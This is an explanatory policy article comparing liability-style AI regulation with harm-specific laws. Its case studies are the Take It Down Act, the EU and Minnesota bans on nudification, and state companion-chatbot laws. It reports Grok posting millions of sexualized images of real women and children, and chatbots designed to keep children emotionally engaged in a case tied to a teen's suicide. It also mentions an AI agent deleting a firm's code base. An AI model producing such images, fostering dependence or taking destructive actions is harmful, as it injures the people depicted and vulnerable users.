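# Governing AI by shared incentives or by named harms: how the two approaches work and how well they adapt

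## What separates the two approaches

Governments regulate artificial intelligence in two broad ways. Some laws name a particular harm, such as sexual deepfakes or biased hiring software, and forbid or regulate it. Others act on the incentives that lawmakers believe lead to many harms, by making companies pay for damage, requiring official approval before a product goes on sale, or restricting how companies earn money. Lawmakers are trying both. American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for policymakers from the Institute for Law & AI.

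One death has prompted bills under both approaches. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after using Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots (AI systems that sustain a personal or emotional relationship with the user). His mother, Megan Garcia, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and to keep children "endlessly engaged", K-12 Dive reported.

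The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the next month, would ban the behaviour. According to Senator Hawley's office, in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the bill would bar companies from offering minors AI companions that simulate relationships. Every chatbot would have to disclose that it is not a human or a professional. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with a minor, or solicited a minor to commit self-harm or violence. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, and the law firm Covington noted that it still had to go before the full Senate.

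Hawley also sponsors a bill of the other kind, the AI LEAD Act, with Senator Dick Durbin. It would classify AI systems as products and give people a federal right to sue when one harms them. Hawley argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and that AI should be no different. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI LEAD Act*, a claimant would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care in design, gave inadequate instructions or warnings, breached an express warranty, or made a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

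If the user had been 30, the GUARD Act's ban on companions and its criminal penalties would not apply, because both depend on the user being a minor. The AI LEAD Act would still let the family sue, though they would have to prove their case against the developer. If a company offered a companion to a 14-year-old who came to no harm, it would violate the GUARD Act, but no one would have an injury to sue over.

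### Triggers and timing

The two approaches differ in their trigger, the fact that must be present before the law applies. The trigger for a harm-specific law is one named harm, use or product type. The root-cause approach instead acts on an incentive that supposedly produces many harms, regardless of which harm appears next. Calling it the root-cause approach assumes that the harms share a cause and that lawmakers have found it.

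A trigger can also be a technical property of an AI model, or the size of the company behind it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) shows how a technical trigger can miss a capable model. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1-mini and an early version of o1, models that improved by "thinking" longer before they answered. o1-mini could outperform many leading models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger based on the company instead, such as its yearly spending on AI research. This could cover models like o1-mini, but it would miss a dangerous system from a company that spends little.

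The table places the main instruments by trigger and by timing. Before-the-fact rules apply before harm occurs, and after-the-fact rules apply once it has.

| Instrument | Approach | Trigger | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Root-cause | Any harm that an AI system causes | After, though the threat of damages influences earlier decisions |
| Licensing | Root-cause | A product or company above some threshold | Before |
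| Business-model rules | Root-cause | A way of earning revenue or keeping users | Before |
| Deepfake bans | Harm-specific | One harm: a fake sexual or deceptive image | Mostly after, through punishment and removal |
| Chatbot laws | Harm-specific | A product type, often combined with the user's age | Before for design and disclosure duties, after for penalties |
| Bias audits | Harm-specific | One harm, discrimination, in a named use such as hiring | Before, or at intervals during use |

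Either approach can use laws specific to AI or technology-neutral laws, which apply whatever tool a person uses. Ordinary negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, is technology-neutral and isn't limited to particular harms. Laws against identity fraud and child sexual abuse material are also neutral, but each names its harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that these laws already cover many foreseeable abuses of AI. The AI LEAD Act is specific to AI but covers many kinds of harm. California's AB 316 is also specific to AI, but its purpose is to keep general law working. It stops defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

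Most real proposals mix types. SB 1047 would have required safety plans in advance and let the state's attorney general seek damages afterwards, but only for "critical harms", which meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that mixed even more types. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it combined a liability-style duty of care for AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm) with a federal power to block unsafe models, which is close to licensing. The reported draft would also override state AI laws, including many that target specific harms.

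### Externalities, rules and standards

Much of the root-cause approach rests on economic reasoning about externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on others and that the actor does not pay. Suppose a safety test would cost a chatbot company $2 million and prevent $10 million of injury to users, while the injuries would cost the company only $1 million in lost business. Skipping the test leaves the company $1 million better off and its users $10 million worse off. If the company had to pay for the injuries, running the test would be cheaper than skipping it, even if no legislator had foreseen that kind of injury. This holds only if victims can prove their claims and the company has the money to pay them.

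Because users are customers, they can sometimes punish a dangerous product by leaving it. Curl and Rozenshtein concede that market pressure alone may curb some harms as consumers grow more sophisticated. That seems to offer little protection to a 14-year-old, and it offers none to a person whose face appears in a deepfake, because that person was never a customer.

A legislature must also decide how specific to make the law. A rule fixes the required conduct in advance, as when a chatbot must disclose that it is not human. A standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves courts to decide what it requires case by case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by cost. Rules cost more to write, because someone must work out the right conduct beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because each company must estimate what a court will demand, and the court must then decide what the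 standard requires in that case.

It follows that rules pay off when the same situation recurs often. Let R be the cost of writing a rule and S the lower cost of writing a standard. Let r be the cost of applying the rule once, and s the higher cost of applying the standard once. Over n applications the rule is cheaper when

R + nr < S + ns, or n > (R − S) / (s − r).

If a rule costs an extra $1 million to write and saves $10,000 each time somebody applies it, it breaks even at 100 applications. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires. But a rule may also prohibit harmless conduct or allow harmful conduct.

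In this calculation, some features of AI favor a rule and others favor a standard. A popular chatbot has similar conversations with an enormous number of people, so a disclosure rule should quickly justify the work of drafting it. But n includes only the cases that arise before the technology outgrows the rule, after which the legislature must incur R again. For a system that does something new every few months, a standard may be better even though each case takes more work to decide.

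Both the root-cause approach and harm-specific laws can use either rules or standards. Texas's SCOPE Act bans targeted advertising to children, which is a rule about revenue. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, named a single harm, algorithmic discrimination, but set a standard by requiring developers to use "reasonable care" against it.

### Four diagnoses of the root cause

People who want to treat the root cause disagree about what it is. In April 2026, the Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, released *The AI Roadmap*, a set of seven principles that contains at least four diagnoses.

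The most familiar problem is harm that companies don't have to pay for. The group argues that AI companies release products despite foreseeable risks and face few consequences when people get hurt. The corresponding remedy is a duty of care backed by liability.

Elsewhere the *Roadmap* blames competition between companies and between nations. Companies do too little safety testing because each believes that if it does not build a system, someone else will. This problem needs a different policy response from unpaid harm, because a developer who expects the winner to take the whole market might accept the risk of lawsuits, and a careful developer who slows down alone falls behind. Tristan Harris made a version of this point in the group's podcast episode *Here’s Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* (2026), arguing that laws must bind all the competitors at once. The diagnosis suggests requiring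 testing and approval before release, and setting international limits.

The third account starts from attention, which social media companies sold to advertisers. Camille Carlton, the group's policy director, argues that AI companies have moved on to a "race to intimacy", in which they use human-sounding speech and constant validation to keep users talking. As Carlton describes it, advertising is only part of the motive. Companies also want data from long, personal conversations so they can improve their models and get closer to dominating the market. If that is right, a rule that covered only advertising would leave much of the incentive in place, and a rule on business models would also have to cover data use and design.

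The remaining candidate is concentrated power. A few companies and individuals make decisions that affect everyone, and they spend money to influence the politicians who might restrain them. On this view, liability and licensing rules will both fall short because the companies will help write them. The usual remedies are antitrust enforcement and more public say over how companies build AI.

Deciding to fix incentives doesn't settle which policy to adopt, because acting on one of these diagnoses can worsen the problem identified by another. Curl and Rozenshtein describe this conflict between addressing the race and addressing concentrated power. Many competing developers provide redundancy and may catch one another's failures, but competition can also lead them to skimp on safety work that earns them nothing. With only a few developers, regulators have fewer firms to watch, but those firms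 gain more political influence. Testing requirements meant to slow a race can also raise compliance costs that large companies absorb more easily than small ones, which concentrates the market further.

### The case for acting on incentives

The Center for Humane Technology's argument is strongest where harms are numerous and unlike each other. Carlton describes present practice as "whack-a-mole" because people try to understand and repair a product's harms only after it has been released and caused them. Pete Furlong, the group's senior policy analyst, wants companies that release harmful products to answer for the harm, whether it is a suicide or an AI agent deleting a firm's entire code base. No sensible legislature would write one harm-specific law to cover both. Furlong also values liability for its flexibility, arguing that lawmakers need fewer prescriptive regulations where companies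 expect to pay for injuries. The group's earlier proposal, *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, went further and described its approach as "future-proof" because the law would not need updating as the technology advanced.

That last claim is too strong, because even if the words of the statute might survive unchanged, somebody still has to decide what reasonable care means for each new kind of system. Under a standard, judges and companies decide this case by case, which by Kaplow's reasoning can cost more in total than a rule would have. Liability alone also does little about the whack-a-mole problem, since a lawsuit too has to wait for an injury. Carlton's answer is independent testing before release.

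Still, the idea carries over readily from one technology to the next. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, Hawley proposed making technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf with little supervision, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). These agents are very different from companion chatbots, but the remedy is much the same. However, Hawley planned a further bill to achieve it.

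Although the group focuses on incentives, it also supports measures against particular harms. It says that no single solution will be enough, and on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast Harris welcomed the news that 45 states had addressed sexually explicit deepfakes. The group is also an interested party, having worked on the lawsuits over the deaths of Setzer and another teenager, Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT.

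### The case for naming the harm

Curl and Rozenshtein instead start with specific harms. They take no position on particular policies, but they argue that an intervention is likely to be more effective the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. They sort AI harms into six groups, from disinformation and bias to security threats and psychological injury, and the actors into seven stages, from chip makers to end users. Under this approach, a legislature should know which harm and which stage it is addressing before it starts drafting.

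Curl and Rozenshtein argue, in part, that AI harms have little in common beyond the technology. The press described both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 as landmark AI legislation, but Colorado's law dealt with bias in automated decisions, while California's deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Hardly any measures against the first problem would help with the second. They conclude that legislatures will probably need many AI bills rather than one omnibus law.

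They also argue that measures become less precise the further they are from the harm. The capability that produces a nonconsensual sexual image also produces art, and a model that can discuss virology in detail might help someone make a weapon or a vaccine. The maker of a chip or a general model often cannot tell how it will be used. A deployer, the company that puts an AI system to use, usually knows much more. A hospital can measure the error rate of a diagnostic tool, and an employer can check a hiring tool for bias.

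Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, has a principle that the "least-cost avoider" should pay for a harm, meaning the party who could have prevented it most cheaply. *Mapping AI Policy* applies this principle to a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Curl and Rozenshtein admit that reasonable people will disagree about which was cheapest. They suggest that developers and deployers should generally be responsible for unpredictable failures such as fabricated facts, and users for deliberate misuse. A law that makes the developer pay for every harm would wrongly hold it responsible for users' deliberate misuse.

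Curl and Rozenshtein argue from legal theory and examples. They do not compare the results of precise laws with those of broad ones, so their principle remains a plausible hypothesis. They acknowledge that precise, sector-by-sector rules leave gaps between agencies, and that a health chatbot that answers both medical and insurance questions may face conflicting obligations. They also consider liability a useful tool because it makes companies bear costs that would otherwise fall on users or society.

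The two approaches therefore differ mainly in who identifies a harm and when. Under a harm-specific law, the legislature identifies it in advance, which gives companies clear notice and can prevent injuries that no payment would repair. Under liability, a court identifies it afterwards, which covers unforeseen harms but leaves the first victims to bear the loss and then find a lawyer. Curl and Rozenshtein worry in particular about people who cannot afford a lawyer and about harms too small for any one person to sue over.

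Naming a harm or product in advance also has a political drawback, because companies can bargain over what each definition covers. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to word state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. Companies will no doubt lobby over the definitions in liability bills too, but it is harder to exempt a particular product from a law that applies to whatever causes an injury.

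## Laws against sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos that show a real person naked or in a sexual act. They should suit a harm-specific law, because the harm is easy to name and almost nobody defends it. The US Congress passed such a law in 2025. Seven months after President Trump signed it, a mainstream chatbot began producing millions of sexualized images of real people, and the law did not cover much of what happened.

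### How the Take It Down Act works

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires online platforms to remove such images on request.

The crime covers authentic images and "digital forgeries", meaning intimate images that software has made or altered and that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online without that person's consent, and that publishing it caused harm or was intended to. The offence does not apply if the image is a matter of public concern, or if the person had voluntarily exposed in public what it shows. If the forgery shows a minor, prosecutors must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire. The maximum prison term is two years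 if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime.

Making the image is not an offence under the Act. Someone who generates a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on a phone has published nothing. (Other federal laws deal with sexual images of children.)

The removal duty falls on "covered platforms", which are websites and apps that serve the public and either mainly provide a forum for users' content or make nonconsensual intimate images available in the regular course of business. The definition leaves out email, broadband providers and most sites that choose their own content, such as streaming services.

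To start the process, the victim, or someone acting for them, must send the platform a signed request that helps it find the image, states a good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. The law firm Orrick points out in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that nobody yet knows what "reasonable efforts" means.

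Platforms had a year to prepare before their duties began on May 19, 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not let victims sue a platform that ignores them. The Violence Against Women Act does let people sue over the disclosure of intimate images, but the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* says it is unsettled whether that right covers deepfakes.

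### The Grok episode

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has an account on X, the social network that xAI also owns. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by January 3 a post from Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards".

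*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in the New York Times, gives the best public count. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41 percent of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, classified a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated that over three million were sexualized images of men, women and children. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which implies about 23,000 overall. By comparison, one of the largest deepfake forums held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

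Neither estimate measures how many of the images were illegal. The Center counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a separate analysis of more than 20,000 images, found that 53 percent contained people in "minimal attire". The Take It Down Act uses the definition of an intimate image in a 2022 statute, which requires, broadly, uncovered private parts, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. An image of a clothed woman edited without her consent to show her in a bikini may humiliate her, but it would usually fall outside that definition.

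The criminal part of the Act was already in force for images that met the definition. It clearly applies to a user who downloads a fake nude and posts it. But users mostly typed a request and let Grok's account post the image, which makes the law harder to apply. A prosecutor could argue that the user published the image through Grok, or that xAI published it, but would have to prove that the defendant did so knowingly. It is unclear whether either argument would succeed.

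The removal duty did not yet apply in January. If it had, X would have been a covered platform, since it mainly hosts users' posts. But the Times estimated that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day, so another 400,000 would have appeared in the 48 hours X would have had to act on one request. One request also would not have protected a woman for long. A new image made from the same photograph is not an identical copy of the old one, so she would have had to find it and make another request.

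Changes to X's product reduced the number of sexualized images. On January 8 X limited image generation to paying users, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that X restricted the feature further on January 14, saying it would no longer let anyone prompt the Grok account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Neither step applied to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual images in private. The Take It Down Act would not cover those images either, unless a user published one or threatened to.

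### Enforcement so far

The FTC began by sending letters in May 2026. It reminded 15 large companies, including X, of their duties, and on May 20 it warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC said these 12 companies appeared to be violating the Act because they gave victims no way to request removal.

In its published sample letter, the FTC (2026) identifies the same fault. It does not object to generating the images, which the Act does not prohibit. A nudify site could therefore fix the problem by adding a working removal form and go on selling its tool. The FTC did reserve its general power to act against unfair business practices, so a removal form might not end a site's legal trouble.

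Prosecutors have targeted those who publish the images. Orrick reports that the US Attorney's office in Brooklyn announced the arrest of two people for violating the Act. In June the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*. In late September the FTC was still asking the public to report platforms (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), and it does not appear to have announced a penalty against a platform so far.

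### The free-speech objection to fast removal

Requiring platforms to remove images quickly helps victims, but it also encourages platforms to remove lawful material. Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the law requires removal of a reported image. If the FTC caught every violation and imposed the maximum penalty, leaving the image up would cost the platform about $530 on average. Taking it down costs almost nothing, and the Act protects platforms from liability for good-faith removals where the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent.

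The Take It Down Act gives the person who posted an image little protection. US copyright law has a similar takedown system, but it lets the poster send a counter-notice and get the material restored. The Act has no such step and no specific penalty for a false request. Its exception for matters of public concern applies to the crime but not to the removal duty. A social network might therefore have to delete a newsworthy intimate image even if prosecutors could not charge the poster under the Act.

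Alan Rozenshtein, co-author of *Mapping AI Policy*, raised the same concern about a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. Fortune quoted him as saying that the law's criminal penalties gave social media companies an incentive to remove "anything that might be a deepfake". The danger of excessive removal is probably smaller with intimate images than with political ones, because a moderator can usually see whether a picture shows a naked person. The picture doesn't show whether that person agreed to its publication, though, and 48 hours leaves little time to find out.

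### The European ban

The European Union regulates the systems that make sexual deepfakes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, and covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

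The conditions differ for providers, the EU's term for companies that put an AI system on the market, and deployers. A provider breaks the law if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. That describes a nudify app. A provider of a general tool such as Grok breaks the law only if all of the following are true:

- The way the system is built, or what it lets users do, makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.
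- Users can get that result without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that comes to light.

Safeguards can include removing sexual material from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or make it sufficiently unlikely. This is a standard in the sense used in the previous section, and what it requires will change as safeguards improve.

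A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system in order to make the banned material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity, so this rule mainly applies to businesses and organizations. The Act leaves the prosecution of individuals to criminal law.

If the ban had applied in January 2026, xAI would have struggled to argue after the first few days that the images were unforeseeable. The ban would also have covered Grok's app and website, because it applies whether or not anyone publishes the result. But the EU's definition, like the American one, leaves out many of the Grok images. The regulation's preamble excludes partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so the ban doesn't cover most bikini edits.

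The EU took 11 months to get from scandal to ban, counting from December 31, 2025. In *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas traces the ban to the negotiating positions that the Council of the EU and the European Parliament took in March 2026. On May 7, just over four months after the images began to spread, they reached a political agreement, which the European Commission announced in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Formal adoption, publication and a period for companies to comply took up most of the next seven months. The law firm Cooley notes that the ban makes no exception for systems already on the market.

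Eleven months is fast for EU legislation, and it depended on some luck. The Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to simplify it and delay its rules for high-risk systems, so legislators could add the ban to a bill that was already pending. The ban also had few opponents. Banning a less obvious harm, or one that emerged when no suitable bill was pending, would probably take longer.

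### Regulating the capability or the content

The two laws reflect a wider disagreement about whether to regulate what an AI system can do or what people do with its output. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction*, an essay in an American law and policy journal, argues for regulating the capability. Traditional platform rules assume that users create content and platforms only host it, so it makes sense to remove the content and punish the user. With Grok, the company that ran the platform also supplied the system that made the images. The essay argues that removing images in this case doesn't address the cause, because the system keeps making more and the work of removal grows with their number.

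The essay applies the same reasoning to X's decision to block certain requests only in some countries. A user elsewhere can still make a fake nude of a woman in Britain, and the image can reach Britain within minutes. The essay therefore recommends worldwide controls on generation.

AI developers often defend a capability by pointing out that it also has lawful uses. A Just Security essay argues that this defence is weak when the harmful use is foreseeable and severe, and when proportionate controls could reduce it. The essay suggests that regulators could extend this product-safety reasoning to models that write malware or impersonate particular people.

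Dean Ball, whose proposal for company-based triggers appeared in the previous section, takes the opposite view. In *The Deepfake Challenge*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, Ball favors laws that hold people liable for disseminating harmful deepfakes. Ball argues that such laws are easier to enforce because they respond to a demonstrated harm, whereas a law making companies prevent deceptive content may require something technically impossible. Such a preventive law could also keep the technology from developing and burden developers whose tools are mostly used lawfully. Ball expects no law to solve the problem entirely.

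Ball's point about enforcement holds for a single case, such as someone posting a fake nude of a former partner, because there is an image, a victim and usually a suspect. It is much less convincing for Grok, where prosecutors would have had to identify the people behind a very large number of requests. xAI has begun suing users who allegedly evaded its safeguards, but lawsuits against individuals are unlikely to keep up with a tool that can make thousands of images an hour.

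The Grok episode also shows that a company running its own system can prevent many sexual deepfakes. X's restrictions cut the number of images within days, although Grok went on producing images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download has much less control, because users can remove the safeguards. The EU regulation allows for this difference, since corrective measures are judged in light of how a company distributes its system. A duty on the provider therefore seems likely to prevent more harm than prosecuting users when the service is hosted, but laws against dissemination may be the only ones that governments can enforce for downloaded models.

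The EU regulation lets developers build systems that can make nude images, and it permits medical uses and clothing try-on apps. But a small company may find it expensive to work out which safeguards are "adequate", and might instead block all nudity, including lawful art.

The EU ban regulates a capability and acts earlier than the Take It Down Act, but it doesn't take the root-cause approach because its trigger is still one named harm. If the same image model helped people forge identity documents, the ban would not apply. Just Security expects harm-specific enforcement to move faster than broad AI laws because regulators don't need to persuade anyone that these images are harmful.

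### Minnesota's stricter version

Some American states have also moved from punishing users to regulating tools. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* reports that Texas and California have passed laws aimed at operators of nudification services. The Minnesota Legislature went furthest with *H.F.No. 1606*, which took effect on August 1, 2026. It bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" an image of an identifiable person, which means adding a realistic intimate part that the original image did not show. The law exempts tools that require real technical skill from the user, which probably protects ordinary photo editors.

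Minnesota's law has no equivalent of the EU's test for adequate safeguards, so a company can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. The law also makes no exception for a person who consents to the image. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so if a tool's filters failed 1,000 times, its owner could face $500 million in penalties. Victims can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages.

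The table compares the duties by the stage at which each one applies.

| Duty | Who must comply | Stage | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act: crime | Anyone | Publication, or a threat to publish | Knowing publication, with harm or a harmful or sexual purpose |
| Take It Down Act: removal | Covered platforms | Removal only | A valid request |
| EU ban: providers | Companies that put a system on the market | Generation | Intended purpose, or a foreseeable result without adequate safeguards |
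| EU ban: deployers | Organizations and professionals using a system | Generation | Use for the purpose of making the material |
| Minnesota ban | Owners and operators of a tool | Generation | A user nudifies an image, or the service does so for the user |

xAI sued on July 27, arguing that Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech. The US Justice Department filed in support of the company, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. So did some critics of xAI's products, at least in public argument. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemned nudify apps and Grok's image feature but called the law "ridiculously overbroad".

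On September 4, federal judge Donovan Frank declined to block the law. He called prohibiting the tools "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). But he based his decision mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional claim.

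On October 2 a federal appeals court put Minnesota's law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). Kosseff expects the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable (*Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, 2026). If the court requires some degree of fault, a state could still try a law closer to the EU's, which penalizes a general-purpose provider only when its safeguards are inadequate.

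## Laws on chatbots for minors

A companion chatbot is harder to define than a fake nude, and much of the dispute over state chatbot laws concerns that definition.

By September 2026, 12 US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

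New York's law was the first to pass. Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* reports that it took effect on November 5, 2025. The law gives users of all ages the same protections. California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, was the first to add protections for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

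### What the laws require

All 12 laws require operators, the companies that offer a chatbot to the public, to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, but the laws differ on when. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. Operators must always notify users they know to be minors, and must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires notice at the start of every interaction and every three hours after that, or every hour for minors. It also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human.

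Every state on the list also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. In California, an operator can't let a chatbot talk to anyone without a protocol that aims to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm and that includes referring the user to a crisis line. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) is less demanding. Its protocol must cover how the chatbot responds, including reasonable efforts to refer the user to help. Tobey and colleagues explain that Oregon's law requires the operator to intervene further, drawing on clinical best practices, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the hotline number.

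Ten of the 12 states, all but New York and Rhode Island, add duties when the user is a minor. Operators generally have to take reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content, give parents some control, and avoid techniques that hold a child's attention or make the child emotionally dependent. Connecticut goes further and bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

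Most of these duties depend on what the operator knows about the user's age. California's apply if the operator "knows" the user is a minor, and Nebraska's if it has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". A 13-year-old who enters a false birth date may therefore get the adult version, and a company that avoids finding out its users' ages may have fewer duties than one that checks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) narrows this gap by requiring operators to use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate age. Those methods reduce users' privacy. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, argued in Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* that no one can verify that a user is a minor without invading privacy.

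Several of the laws forbid chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. An operator breaks Nebraska's ban only by knowingly and intentionally making the chatbot state explicitly that it is designed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care. An operator would probably not be liable if its chatbot played a therapist in a story the user had started. Colorado's restriction also covers other professions, including dietitians and attorneys. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight more state laws that deal only with mental health chatbots.

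The laws also differ in their penalties and in who can enforce them. Under California's SB 243, an injured person can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. The law leaves other legal claims intact, so families can still sue under general law over deaths linked to chatbots. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. In Nebraska, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and civil penalties are capped at $500,000 per operator, regardless of how many children are affected.

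### Three products under three definitions

These duties apply only if the product meets the statute's definition. California's covers an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions.

New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". The system must do so by meeting three conditions joined by "and":

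- It remembers earlier sessions and the user's preferences, and uses them to personalize the interaction.
- It asks unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user.
- It keeps up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

Nebraska's 2026 law covers publicly available software that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". Software can be covered without having memory or showing any sign of a relationship. The law therefore looks the broadest of the three, though it also has the longest list of exemptions.

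California's law probably covers a general assistant with memory that a teenager uses for homework and, on bad nights, for company, even if it never raises the teenager's feelings unless the teenager does. The test is what the system is capable of, whatever its maker intended. The state exempts chatbots used "only" for purposes such as productivity or customer service, but this one is also used for company. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* similarly warned, before the bill became law, that the definition might capture virtual assistants with seemingly innocuous purposes.

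The assistant probably falls outside New York's law because it asks no unprompted questions about emotions. If a single update made it open conversations by asking whether the teenager still felt anxious about school, it would meet the condition it now fails, though the state would still have to show that the company had designed it to simulate a relationship. New York also exempts systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help.

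Nebraska's law covers the assistant if the company offers it as a separate app. But the law exempts "a feature within another software application", so the same assistant might not be covered inside a word processor or a social network.

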